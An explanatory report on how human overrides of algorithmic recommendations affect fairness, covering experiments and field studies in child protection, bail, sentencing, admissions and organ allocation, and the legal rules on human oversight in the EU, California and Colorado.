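A designer may also be unable to make both the algorithm and the final decision fair. Gillis and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Morgan and Pass on people who classify cases with a machine's help. It shows that, outside trivial cases, the machine's classifications and the person's cannot both be free of discrimination.

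### Estimating maths scores

Gillis and colleagues tested their idea in an online experiment in which 1,241 participants made 14,248 estimates. Each participant saw up to twelve profiles, each listing the age, sex and education of someone who had taken a six-question maths test in an earlier study. Participants earned more for accurate estimates.

Participants also had an "assistant", which was just the average score of earlier test-takers. The researchers randomly varied whether it averaged the scores of everyone, people of a similar age, or people of a similar age and education. In half of these versions, they calculated the average separately for men and women.

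Women had scored higher than men, but participants whose assistant gave a single average for both sexes estimated lower scores for women on average. When the assistant gave separate averages, the difference between participants' estimates for men and women was indistinguishable from zero.

Those figures are weighted to match the original test-takers, among whom fewer women than men had a four-year degree. The profiles included equal numbers of men and women, with the same mix of ages and education. Without the weights, participants given the combined average rated men and women about equally. Separate averages led them to rate women higher, which was closer to the truth but increased the gap between men and women with similar profiles.

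Participants therefore don't seem to have believed that a woman was worse at maths than a man of the same age and education. They misjudged how education related to scores for each sex, which lowered the average estimate for women because fewer women had degrees. But the model starts with a person who exaggerates the difference between otherwise similar people. The experiment is better evidence that separate averages make estimates more accurate than that they make estimates more equal. Gillis and colleagues call these results preliminary.

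### Evidence from child protection

*Better Together* (2025) reports a field experiment in which child-protection workers had an algorithm's risk score for some cases but not others. Having the score reduced the racial gap in investigations among children with low scores. Without it, workers may have relied on stereotypes when judging a Black child's risk. The score let them compare the child with other low-risk children of any race instead.

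This resembles the case of the recruiter who corrects her beliefs after seeing better figures, although the evidence here is about an individual child rather than a group average. The workers may have been unusually receptive, since they told the researchers they wanted greater equality. *Better Together* leaves open whether workers with other beliefs or training would respond the same way.

That experiment compares workers who have an algorithm with workers who don't. Measuring how overrides affect fairness requires comparing workers' decisions with what the algorithm would have decided alone. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) does this for Allegheny County, using four years of screening decisions and interviews with staff.

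If the county had followed the tool alone, the share of Black children it investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher than the share of white children. With child welfare workers making the decisions, the gap was 9 points. In interviews, workers said they considered the family's whole situation and made allowances for things the tool handled badly. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022) repeated the analysis with updated data from the county, and the main finding held.

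*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) summarises the finding as workers reducing the tool's bias by overriding erroneous decisions. The smaller gap doesn't establish that the decisions were erroneous. The gap would also have fallen from 20 points to 9 if workers had reversed 27.5 percent of the tool's recommendations in each direction at random. That is a high override rate, but staff did often depart from the tool in its first years.

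The overrides were probably not random, since De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff could often tell when a displayed score was too low. But some of the narrowing may have come from inconsistent decisions rather than from staff spotting errors. The comparison is also hypothetical because the tool never made decisions alone, and the size of its gap depends on the cutoff the researchers used to turn scores into decisions.

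It is also unclear which decision is favourable. An unnecessary investigation can be intrusive and traumatic, but a necessary one may protect a child. The gap in investigation rates would have narrowed if workers spared Black families needless investigations, which would make the system fairer, but also if they missed more Black children in danger, which would make it worse for those children. A researcher would need error rates for each group to tell which happened, and the county's records can't fully supply them.

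### Evidence from the courts

Albright's 2019 paper *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* found that the racial gap in Kentucky judges' initial bail decisions widened after the state's lenient bail recommendation took effect, even though the recommendation made no mention of race.

Part of the reason was that judges in counties with larger white populations followed the new recommendation more often than judges in counties with larger Black populations. This can create a statewide gap even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike, as in this invented example, where the algorithm recommends release for everyone.

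| | White defendants | Black defendants | Recommendations the judge follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| First county | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| Second county | 200 | 800 | 40% |
| Released across both counties | 72% | 48% | |

Training judges to treat defendants equally would not narrow this 24-point gap, because each judge already does so. To narrow it, the state would have to persuade judges in the second county to follow the recommendation more often.

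Geography did not fully explain the results in Kentucky, because Albright also found that the same judge was more likely to override the recommendation for a moderate-risk Black defendant than for a similar white one. This is stronger evidence of unequal treatment, but judges may have heard about relevant differences between defendants with the same risk level that are not in the data. They may also have interpreted the same risk level differently depending on the defendant's race, which would be a bias in how they used the algorithm rather than a reason to distrust it.

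Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied judges who received risk scores when sentencing people for felonies. The scores led to longer sentences for higher-risk defendants and shorter ones for lower-risk defendants. But judges also systematically departed from the recommendations. They tended to be lenient towards young defendants, who often had high scores because young people reoffend more.

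Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, because young people seem less to blame for what they do. An analyst who cares only about predicting crime would count that leniency as a mistake, but Stevenson and Doleac interpret the departures as a sign that judges had aims besides preventing crime. The scores produced no detectable improvement in public safety and no fall in imprisonment.

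Black defendants seem to have fared less well under judges' discretion. Stevenson's lecture summary in *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2021) mentions racial disparities in both the risk score and how judges applied it. The discretion that let judges correct for the score's harshness towards young defendants may therefore also have let them treat defendants differently by race. It is unclear whether removing that discretion would have helped Black defendants, because strict use of the score would have carried its disparities into every sentence.

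In both states, comparing people with the same score assumes that the score reflects the same risk in each group. If a tool overstates the risk of Black defendants, judges should override it more often in their favour, and equal override rates would leave the error in place. If it understates their risk, judges who override it more often against them may be correcting the error. An override gap is therefore easier to interpret if the agency has checked the scores against outcomes for each group.

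### One committee or many professors

Overrides also affect fairness because people choose whose cases to review. A 2025 model of PhD admissions compares a central committee that admits everyone whose test score is above a cutoff with professors who review applications and choose students themselves. The professors are the principals, and the committee acts like an algorithm, ranking everyone by one imperfect score.

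A professor cares about a student's general ability and about how well the student's interests fit her research. She values a student at

α × fit + (1 − α) × ability,

where α is the importance of fit. The committee's test measures only ability. The professor can judge both, with some error, but each application takes time to review. She sets a minimum standard and reviews applications until she has filled her places. A higher standard gets her better students but means reading more applications for each place.

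The results below come from the model's formulas, assuming that fit and ability matter equally and vary equally, and that the error in each measurement has a quarter of the variance of what it measures. Quality is in standard deviations above the average applicant, and each review takes time worth 0.1.

| Who chooses | Average quality, as the professor sees it | Quality minus reviewing time |
|---|---|---|
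| Professor | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Committee, admitting the top 10% by test score | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Committee, admitting the top 2% by test score | 1.53 | 1.53 |

In this case, the committee chooses better students than the professor if it admits about 6 percent of applicants or fewer. Even when its choices are slightly worse, she may prefer to let it decide because that saves her so much time. Dividing the places between the two methods never gives a higher average quality than using the better one for every place.

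If professors care only about fit, they always choose better students than the committee, whose test reveals nothing about fit. But the advantage of letting professors choose doesn't always grow as fit becomes more important. Students who are both able and a good fit are rarer than students who are only one or the other, so professors who want both must read more applications or lower their standards.

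The model also includes a second group of applicants with the same spread of ability and fit. Professors find this group harder to assess, perhaps because its members come from universities they don't know. Suppose the variance of the error in judging these applicants is 36 percent of the variance in their quality, compared with 25 percent for the familiar group. The best students a professor can find in the second group are then worth 0.70 each after subtracting reviewing time, compared with 0.75 in the familiar group.

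That small difference is enough to exclude the second group completely. The professor gets more from each hour she spends on the familiar group, so she fills every place from it and never opens the other applications. She isn't prejudiced, and she judges the average quality of both groups correctly.

The exclusion is this complete only because the model assumes a very large pool of applicants. A decision-maker who ran out of good candidates in the familiar group would turn to the other one. But a milder version could easily arise with overrides. A manager who looks for exceptions only among applicants whose backgrounds she understands will reverse some rejections in one group and hardly any in the other, even if she judges every application she reads fairly.

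If she had to take some students from the second group, those she chose would have an average quality of 1.18 in the example, compared with 1.25 for the others. Her colleagues might wrongly conclude that the second group was less able, when the gap arose only because she found it harder to tell its stronger students from its weaker ones.

The committee reads every score, so it admits people from both groups. If the test is also noisier for the second group, a cutoff that admits 10 percent of the familiar group admits about 11 percent of the second, because more noise produces more very high scores. If the committee discounted scores it trusted less, it would admit about 9 percent of the second group. Both rates are much closer to outcome parity than the professor's rate of zero.

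In this example, giving the choice to a strict committee improves both quality and fairness, while giving it to a committee that admits the top 10 percent improves fairness but lowers quality. This could change if the test consistently understated one group's ability, as it might for students who can't afford coaching or a second attempt. Professors who could recognize ability the scores missed might then be fairer than the committee. A strict committee could still improve quality but reduce fairness, and a lenient one might improve neither.

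## How can a fairness rule limit overrides?

An employer or regulator worried about unfair overrides can set rules for the reasons behind them, how often they occur in each group, or the final decisions. It can also leave people free to decide, then check the records itself.

| What the rule covers | Example for a firm that tests applicants | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Managers may override only for a listed reason, such as a missing licence | A manager can write down a listed reason and act on another |
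| Override rates by group | Managers must override equally often in each group | The overrides may help one group and hurt the other |
| Final outcomes by group | Hiring rates may differ by at most 10 percentage points | Managers must sometimes ignore what they know |
| Later audit | Managers choose freely, and an auditor reviews the pattern each year | Applicants have already lost the jobs by then |

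A rule about the reasons for overrides works only if somebody can check those reasons. An auditor can confirm that an applicant lacked a licence, but not that he was a "poor fit". In Kentucky, judges had to give a reason for an override, but the words "flight risk" were enough.

Override rates are easy to calculate, but they don't distinguish overrides that favour applicants from those that go against them, so two groups with equal rates can have unequal outcomes. If a test recommends hiring 50 of 100 applicants from each group, and the firm overrides it eight times in favour of applicants in the first group and eight times against applicants in the second, the firm hires 58 people from the first and 42 from the second.

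The firm could rule out this pattern by requiring equal override rates across groups for each direction separately. But this would do little to narrow a gap in the recommendations. Reversing one recommendation in ten at random, as in the earlier example, narrows a 20-point gap only to 16 points.

### The price of an outcome limit

A limit on the final gap avoids both problems, but it restricts how the decision-maker can use private information. To see how much, let *b* be her estimate of the benefit of accepting an applicant, based on the algorithm's score and everything else she knows. With no limit, she should accept anyone whose *b* is above zero.

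Suppose the two groups make up shares *n*₁ and *n*₂ of all applicants, and their acceptance rates are *A*₁ and *A*₂, with *A*₁ the higher. The principal wants the largest average benefit per applicant, but the gap *A*₁ − *A*₂ may not exceed *g*. The standard method is to maximise

average benefit − λ(*A*₁ − *A*₂ − *g*),

where λ is the price of the limit. It measures how fast the average benefit would rise if the principal allowed a slightly wider gap.

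With *N* applicants, the first group has *n*₁*N* members, so accepting one more of them raises that group's rate by 1 ÷ (*n*₁*N*). This adds λ ÷ (*n*₁*N*) to the average penalty, or λ/*n*₁ to the total. The firm should therefore accept someone from the first group only if *b* is at least λ/*n*₁. Accepting one more person from the second group narrows the gap and lowers the total penalty by λ/*n*₂, so that group's threshold falls to −λ/*n*₂.

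Suppose a firm has 3,000 applicants from the first group, with benefits spread evenly from −4 to 6, and 1,000 from the second, with benefits spread evenly from −6 to 4.

| Largest gap allowed | Threshold, first group | Threshold, second group | Hires from each group | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (the gap is 20 points) | 0 | 0 | 1,800 and 400 | 6,200 |
| 10 points | 0.25 | −0.75 | 1,725 and 475 | 6,162.5 |
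| 0 | 0.50 | −1.50 | 1,650 and 550 | 6,050 |

The second group's threshold moves three times as far because the group is a third the size, so it takes fewer people to change its rate. Closing the whole gap reduces the total benefit four times as much as closing half of it, because the firm starts with the changes that reduce the benefit least.

An override in favour of a first-group applicant must now bring a larger gain. Suppose the algorithm recommends rejecting an applicant because the score implies a benefit of −1. Without a limit, a manager should hire the applicant if what she learned at interview adds at least 1 to that estimate. With a limit of 10 points, what she learned must add at least 1.25 for a first-group applicant, but only 0.25 for a second-group one.

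The limit therefore stops the manager from using her private information about borderline cases. She must reject 75 first-group applicants whom she has correctly judged slightly worth hiring, and hire 75 second-group applicants whom she has correctly judged slightly not worth hiring. She can still act on a decisive fact, such as a forged qualification. If the firm instead closed the gap by banning overrides and adjusting the test's cutoffs, she could not act on decisive facts either.

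Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, prove that no other system design can beat group-specific thresholds. Hardt and colleagues and Corbett-Davies and colleagues had shown this for complete parity, and the new proof also covers partial limits. It assumes that the firm may use group membership. But a trained model that has no access to group membership can still end up with different thresholds if membership can be inferred from other data.

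Another definition of fairness requires the people accepted from each group to succeed at the same rate. Under this rule, the best policy may be to accept the *less* promising members of one group. A manager would then have a reason to reject an applicant from that group whom they knew to be excellent.

### When the limit corrects a bias

These calculations assume that the manager wants what the firm wants. Suppose instead that she is biased against the second group and hires from it only when the benefit is at least 2. Without a limit, she hires 60 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second. The table shows the firm's total benefit when each manager meets the limit in the way she prefers.

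| Largest gap allowed | Unbiased manager | Biased manager |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 6,200 | 6,000 |
| 20 points | 6,200 | 6,150 |
| 10 points | 6,162.5 | 6,112.5 |
| 0 | 6,050 | 6,000 |

A limit of 20 points makes the firm better off when the manager is biased. She hires 150 more people from the second group, but she also turns away 150 people from the first group whom the firm would have liked to hire, because she prefers to meet the limit partly by rejecting them. Complete parity leaves the firm no better off than having no limit.

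The best limit in this example is the gap that an unbiased manager would produce, which the firm would have to know in advance. These totals also count only the benefit to the firm. A regulator who values equal access to jobs for its own sake might accept the loss from a stricter limit.

### Making discretion depend on the record

A regulator can also let a firm's past hiring determine how much freedom it keeps. In *A Delegation Approach to Regulating Hiring Discrimination*, Martellini and Menzio (2023) model a regulator that delegates hiring to a biased firm. The firm knows more about applicants than the regulator does, and the regulator can't pay or fine it.

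In the basic model, one applicant from the disfavoured group arrives in each period. Hiring someone of quality *x* is worth *x* to the regulator but only *x* − η to the firm, where η is the firm's bias. Only the firm can see *x*. Rejecting the applicant is worth zero to both.

Suppose applicants' quality is spread evenly from −1 to 1 and the firm's bias is 0.6. A firm free to choose hires only the best 20 percent of applicants, which is worth an average of 0.16 per applicant to the regulator. An unbiased firm would hire half of them, worth 0.25. If the regulator took control, it couldn't judge quality, so it would have to hire everyone or no one, and the average would be zero either way.

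But the regulator can threaten to take control. Suppose it announces that if the firm rejects today's applicant, there is a 5 percent chance that the regulator will hire every applicant from then on. Otherwise the firm will keep control forever. Keeping control is worth 0.04 per period to the firm and losing it is worth −0.6, so a rejection lowers the firm's expected future payoff by 5 percent of the 0.64 difference, or 0.032 per period. If the firm values each period at 90 percent of the one before, all future periods together count nine times as much as today, so it lowers its hiring threshold by 9 × 0.032, from 0.6 to about 0.31.

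Today's decision is now worth about 0.23 to the regulator instead of 0.16. The average value over all periods rises only from 0.160 to 0.162, because this threat lasts for one period and the regulator sometimes has to carry it out.

The optimal rule renews the pressure on the firm in every period. The firm starts with discretion, and a takeover moves further away with each hire from the disfavoured group and closer with each rejection. The closer a takeover is, the stronger the firm's incentive to hire from that group. When a takeover is more distant, the firm can follow its own preferences more. If the firm's record becomes poor enough, a lottery decides whether it keeps its discretion for now or loses it permanently.

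Martellini and Menzio prove that the firm is certain to lose control eventually, however well it has behaved. The regulator never promises permanent freedom, because a firm close to that point would lose almost nothing by hiring slightly more fairly, while the regulator would gain noticeably. The firm therefore always remains at risk, and at some point it has a run of rejections long enough to make it lose control.

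A takeover is bad for both sides, and in the example it lowers the regulator's average from 0.16 to zero. Both would therefore prefer to cancel it when the time came, and a firm that expected this would ignore the threat. The rule can also push a firm with a poor record to hire people whom even the regulator would reject. And it punishes rejections whether or not the applicants were weak, so an unlucky firm can suffer as much as a prejudiced one.

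Martellini and Menzio argue that a quota would be too restrictive when both sides care about quality. Under their rule, a firm can turn down a poor applicant and make up for it later. Frankel's required average also let managers trade one choice against another, but it depended on test scores. Martellini and Menzio's rule needs only a record of who was hired, although the regulator has to know the size of the bias and how quality varies. If the bias is small relative to the variation in quality, the regulator may do best to leave the firm alone.

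The same analysis applies when the firm can choose between applicants from a disfavoured group and those from another. In this case, the regulator hires only from the disfavoured group after a takeover.

### Can thresholds differ by group?

A regulator in the United States could hardly use that last step, and an employer that set different thresholds by race would also risk breaking the law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits *disparate treatment*, which means treating people differently because of their race, sex or another protected trait. It also prohibits *disparate impact*, where a neutral practice such as a test disproportionately excludes a group and the employer can't show that the practice is job-related and necessary. An employer with a large gap in hiring rates may fear a disparate-impact claim, but using group thresholds to close the gap could lead to a disparate-treatment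 claim. Since 1991, the law has also expressly banned using different cutoff scores by race or sex on employment tests.

The leading case on this conflict is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2009. The city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters an exam for promotion to lieutenant and captain. Of the 19 candidates whose scores made them eligible for immediate promotion, 17 were white, two were Hispanic and none was Black. The city feared a disparate-impact lawsuit, so it threw out the results and promoted nobody. White firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued.

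The Court ruled for the firefighters by five votes to four. It held that the city had discarded the results because of race, which was disparate treatment. An employer may do this to avoid disparate-impact liability only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would be liable. A large statistical gap isn't enough without strong evidence that the test was not job-related and necessary, or that the employer had refused an equally valid alternative with less effect on the excluded group. Justice Ginsburg argued in dissent that an employer should need only good cause to doubt its test.

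New Haven overrode a test for every candidate at once, and lawyers disagree about what the ruling means for other corrections. Richard Primus, a law professor, set out three readings in *The Future of Disparate Impact* (2010). Under the broadest reading, any action taken to reduce a racial gap is disparate treatment that needs a special justification. Under another, courts may order such remedies but employers may not adopt them on their own. Under the narrowest, the city's mistake was to hurt identifiable people who had already studied for the exam and passed it.

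On the broadest reading of *Ricci*, a firm might need a special justification even to replace a model because of its effect on one race. Pauline Kim reads the case more narrowly in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017). She argues that it does not stop an employer from auditing a model and changing it for future applicants, because nobody is entitled to the old one. The opinion gives her some support, since the Court said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to be fair to people of every race.

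None of these readings makes it safe to tell managers that a white applicant needs a gain of 1.25 and a Black applicant 0.25. A limit on the final gap is also risky, even if it states no thresholds, because managers can meet it only by considering race in individual decisions. An employer takes less risk if it applies the same list of acceptable reasons to everybody, checks whether managers use it evenly, and looks for a better test before the next round of hiring.

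The federal government has since become less willing to pursue disparate-impact cases. In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, directing agencies to give such cases low priority. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its rules for organisations that receive federal funds. Neither step repealed Title VII, so workers can still bring these claims themselves. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that members of majority groups don't need stronger evidence than anyone else to bring a discrimination claim. Employers therefore face less federal pressure to close a racial gap, and they still risk a lawsuit if they use race to do so.

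### Skipping patients on the organ list

The American system for allocating donated organs limits overrides mainly through rules about the reasons for them and through later audits. Fairness here concerns each patient's place in a queue, not parity between groups. According to the federal health department, HHS (2025), a computer produces a "match run" for each organ, which ranks patients by medical urgency, distance and other criteria. Local organ procurement organisations recover organs from donors and offer them to patients in that order. If a patient's hospital declines an organ, the offer passes to the next patient.

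Sometimes the procurement organisation skips patients without offering them the organ. OPTN's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)*, a web page from the national network that sets allocation policy, defines this as a departure from the match run that is inconsistent with the network's policy. The organisation must record a reason code for each patient it skips, such as "donor medical urgency" or "other, specify".

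Such overrides used to be rare. In 2024, procurement organisations skipped patients in 19 percent of transplants from deceased donors, about six times the share of a few years earlier, according to *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network* in Becker's Hospital Review. The *Sample OPO Allocation Compliance Report* from HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the transplant network, gives a somewhat lower rate for December 2024 to November 2025, but that is the rate at the median procurement organisation, not the share of all transplants.

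| Organ | Allocated out of sequence at the median organisation |
|---|---|
| Kidney | 18.5% |
| Liver | 16.1% |
| Lung | 10.7% |
| Heart | 4.9% |
| All organs | 15.5% |

The main defence of overriding the ranking is speed. Thomas Fishbein, a transplant surgeon quoted in WTOP's *New public dashboard aims to track the fairness of the allocation*, describes a balance between offering an organ fairly and placing it before it goes to waste. Many hospitals decline kidneys from older or sicker donors. A coordinator who knows which hospital will take one has information that the ranking lacks, and can save hours by calling that hospital first.

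That defence is strongest when a coordinator has already tried many patients on the list. *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?* (Yu, 2026) reports that this has become less common. As the number of kidneys allocated out of sequence rose to 4,595 in 2024, at least ten times the 2020 figure, the median position at which organisations left the list moved from 393 to 28. Some coordinators may recognise a difficult kidney early, but it is hard to believe they became so much better at this in a few years.

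The network adds that the share of organs going unused rose along with out-of-sequence allocation. But procurement organisations were also recovering more hard-to-place organs, which could have increased both. Nobody can observe whether a kidney allocated out of sequence would otherwise have gone unused. The audit data don't help much, because HRSA's reports leave out organs that no hospital accepted.

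Patients who are skipped usually don't find out. Dialysis Patient Citizens (2025), a patient group, told HRSA that departures from the list should be "rare and limited to actual emergencies". It opposed skipping patients only because a coordinator expects refusals, and warned that this invites favouritism and side payments. That worry has some basis, since HRSA (2025) noted in a February letter that members of the network's standards committee had been concerned by how many organs went out of sequence to a local hospital with business ties to a procurement organisation's chief executive.

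In the same letter, HRSA rejected avoiding waste as a general defence. Federal rules contain an exception for organs that would otherwise be wasted, but HRSA reads it as applying to transplant hospitals, not procurement organisations. A hospital may use the exception when an organ has arrived and the intended patient can't receive it. It must explain the circumstances each time. HRSA also ordered the network to plan an audit of the "other, specify" code and to refer suspicious patterns for investigation. It objected to offers made by personal phone and text message, which leave no record in the official system.

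In August 2025, the health department launched a public dashboard of out-of-sequence allocation. HRSA now also produces a monthly report on each of the 55 procurement organisations. The report compares the organisation's rate of out-of-sequence allocation with the others' rates. It also lists the reason codes the organisation uses and the five hospitals that receive the largest shares of its out-of-sequence organs. According to an HRSA memo (2025), a separate Medicare programme monitors how often and why top-ranked patients do not receive a kidney first offered to them.

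Behaviour seems to have changed quickly. HRSA (2025) reported early signs of better compliance by May 2025, and the network's board heard in April 2026 that out-of-sequence allocation had fallen since 2025 (OPTN, 2026). The board's minutes give no figures, and they attribute the fall to the extra oversight without a comparison that could confirm it. Total transplants still rose in 2025, to just over 49,000, according to The Independent's *Less-than-perfect organs for transplant list recipients is Medicare's latest proposal*. That is mildly reassuring about waste, although growth was slower than before and the number of deceased donors fell.

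The network is also considering changes to the ranking process that would make many overrides unnecessary. Proposals in the January minutes from OPTN (2026) would set criteria for identifying hard-to-place kidneys and move them to a faster pathway with time limits. Several hospitals could then evaluate the same kidney at once, and it would go to the highest-ranked patient whose hospital accepted it. The coordinator's main private information is which hospitals are willing to take the kidney, and this process would reveal that without letting her choose the recipient. The proposals were conceptual in January, and in April the board heard that several parts of the work were still in development or on hold, especially those needing major changes to the computer system.

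## What does the law require of human oversight?

A legal duty of human oversight can mean that someone must have the power to override a system, or that someone must review its decisions. If a supervisor can reverse any dismissal that her employer's software recommends but never opens a file, the employer has provided the power to override but no review.

The table compares five sets of rules. In the European Union, the AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data. California has a new law on workplace discipline and dismissal, SB 947, and separate privacy rules on automated decisions. Colorado's SB 26-189 covers technology that influences important decisions about individuals.

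| Rules | Who must be able to override | What that person must know | Must somebody review the case? | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Staff assigned to oversee a high-risk system | The system's limits, how to read its output, and the risk of automation bias | Not usually | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Someone acting for the organisation | Not stated in the article | Yes, if the affected person asks | May 2018 |
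| California SB 947 | A reviewer, who can block use of the output | Not stated | Yes, if the employer relied primarily on the system | July 2027 |
| California privacy rules | A reviewer, if the firm wants the decision to count as human | How to understand and evaluate the output | Yes, for that purpose | January 2027 for existing uses |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Whoever reconsiders an adverse decision | The developer must document the technology's known limits | Yes, on request, where commercially reasonable | January 2027 |

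### The AI Act's power to override

The AI Act's oversight duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including recruitment, dismissal and credit scoring, and Annex I lists laws on products that may contain AI, such as medical devices. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

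- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular case
- stop it safely.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must then choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A clerk who fully understands a system but can't change a decision without her manager's consent may therefore be unsuitable. Deployers must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them.

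Neither article generally requires a person to examine each case. Xu's result that requiring human decisions can do harm therefore applies to the Act only where a deployer chooses to have a person decide every case or another law requires it.

Remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, is an exception. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before a deployer acts on it. If each missed one false match in ten, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only one in a hundred. But two people looking at the same blurred photograph will often make the same mistake, so the real gain is probably smaller. EU or national lawmakers can waive the double check for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

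The requirement on automation bias is unusual because it writes a psychological finding into law. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the requirement, argues that the law's focus on providers neglects two causes of the bias, the system's design and the context in which people use it. For example, a provider can warn recruiters against trusting a ranking too much, but the employer decides how long they have to review each application. The duty is also hard to enforce because a recruiter can be aware of the bias and still have it.

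### A later start

The oversight duties for Annex III uses were due to start in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 as the start date for AI covered by the product laws in Annex I. The regulation cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities as part of the reason for the changes.

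If a system is already on the market when the duties begin, they apply only if its design changes significantly after that date. A private firm that installs a recruitment tool in November 2027 might therefore never have to meet them. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

The regulation left the text of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged, but it softened a separate duty to train staff. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to be competent and trained. The Commission may also limit the oversight requirements for AI in products where product law already gives equal or better protection.

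### Article 22 and the credit score

Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. The person can then ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

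The article doesn't specify how thorough the intervention must be. Guidelines that European data protection authorities endorsed in 2018 call for a reviewer who has the authority and ability to change the decision and who assesses all the relevant data, including anything new that the person affected supplies. That is close to a fresh look at the case, but the guidelines aren't binding law.

Determining whether a decision is based *solely* on automated processing is harder, because a firm might add a person who approves every automated recommendation. The leading ruling on this is the Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA case.

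SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the information it held about her and to delete the entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it refused to disclose which factors it had used and how it had weighted them. It also argued that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

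The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision when a client such as a bank "draws strongly" on it. Its reasoning had three steps:

1. "Decision" has a broad meaning, which can include the calculation of a score.
2. SCHUFA produced the score automatically.
3. The score significantly affected the applicant, because the German court had found that a low one led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

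The Court was concerned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in the law. Under that reading, SCHUFA could have withheld an explanation because it had made no decision, and the bank could not have given one because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Under the ruling, SCHUFA itself must qualify for one of the three exceptions. The Court left the German court to decide whether German law provided a valid one.

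Whether a score falls under Article 22 depends on how much influence it has in practice, so a bank employee's formal power to override it doesn't take it outside the article. The Court gave no percentage at which influence becomes strong enough, and most cases will be less clear than one where a low score almost always means refusal. The Dane County judge, for instance, departed from the recommendation in about three in ten cases.

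This test measures how much the decisions depend on the score, not how good they are. If a bank tossed coins to decide which low-scoring applicants should get a loan anyway, it would depend less on the score but probably make worse lending decisions.

### Will Article 22 change?

The European Commission has proposed changes to Article 22 as part of a wider package on data law. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, objects that the changes would replace the general ban on automated decisions and make such decisions easier. One change would clarify that a firm may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it instead.

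National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, seemed reluctant at first. The digital rights network EDRi reported in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early Council draft appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament had not yet adopted its own position when The Paypers published *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. Once it has, the institutions must negotiate a common text. Until they adopt one, the existing Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling continue to apply.

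### Checking a dismissal in California

The enacted text of California's SB 947, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bans employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If an employer relies *primarily* on the system's output, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision before it acts. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027.

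If the reviewer finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, or the employer can't corroborate it, the law bars the employer from using it to make the decision. The employee could still lose the job, since the employer may have other evidence. The law also doesn't set any standard for the reviewer's training or seniority.

The meaning of "corroborate" is the weak point. Suppose software recommends dismissing a delivery driver because she is often late, but the clock in her scanner runs 20 minutes fast. A reviewer who spoke to customers would discover the error, but one who looked only at the scanner's log would see the same late deliveries and confirm the recommendation. The law allows either approach, because the reviewer may use the data behind the output or other relevant information. Checking the log could reveal a mistake in the software's calculations, but it would give the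 reviewer no new evidence about whether the driver was late.

An earlier, stricter version of the bill would have required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation" and compile supporting information, according to a California Legislature analysis. The National Law Review reports that Newsom had also vetoed a broader bill in 2025.

The law doesn't define what it means to rely primarily on a system. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects this to be the central dispute in early cases (*California's "No Robo Bosses Act" Is Now Law*, 2026). An employer could claim that a manager's opinion mattered more than the score. But once someone shows that the employer used an automated system in a disciplinary decision, the employer has to prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

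When an employer has relied primarily on a system to make a decision, it must tell the employee so in writing and confirm that a person corroborated the output. The employee can ask for a description of the data about her that the system used. In the driver's case, that description might help her more than the review, because she could notice that the delivery times were wrong.

The law covers public and private employers but not independent contractors. A union can waive the law's protections in a collective agreement, if the agreement is explicit and protects workers from algorithmic management.

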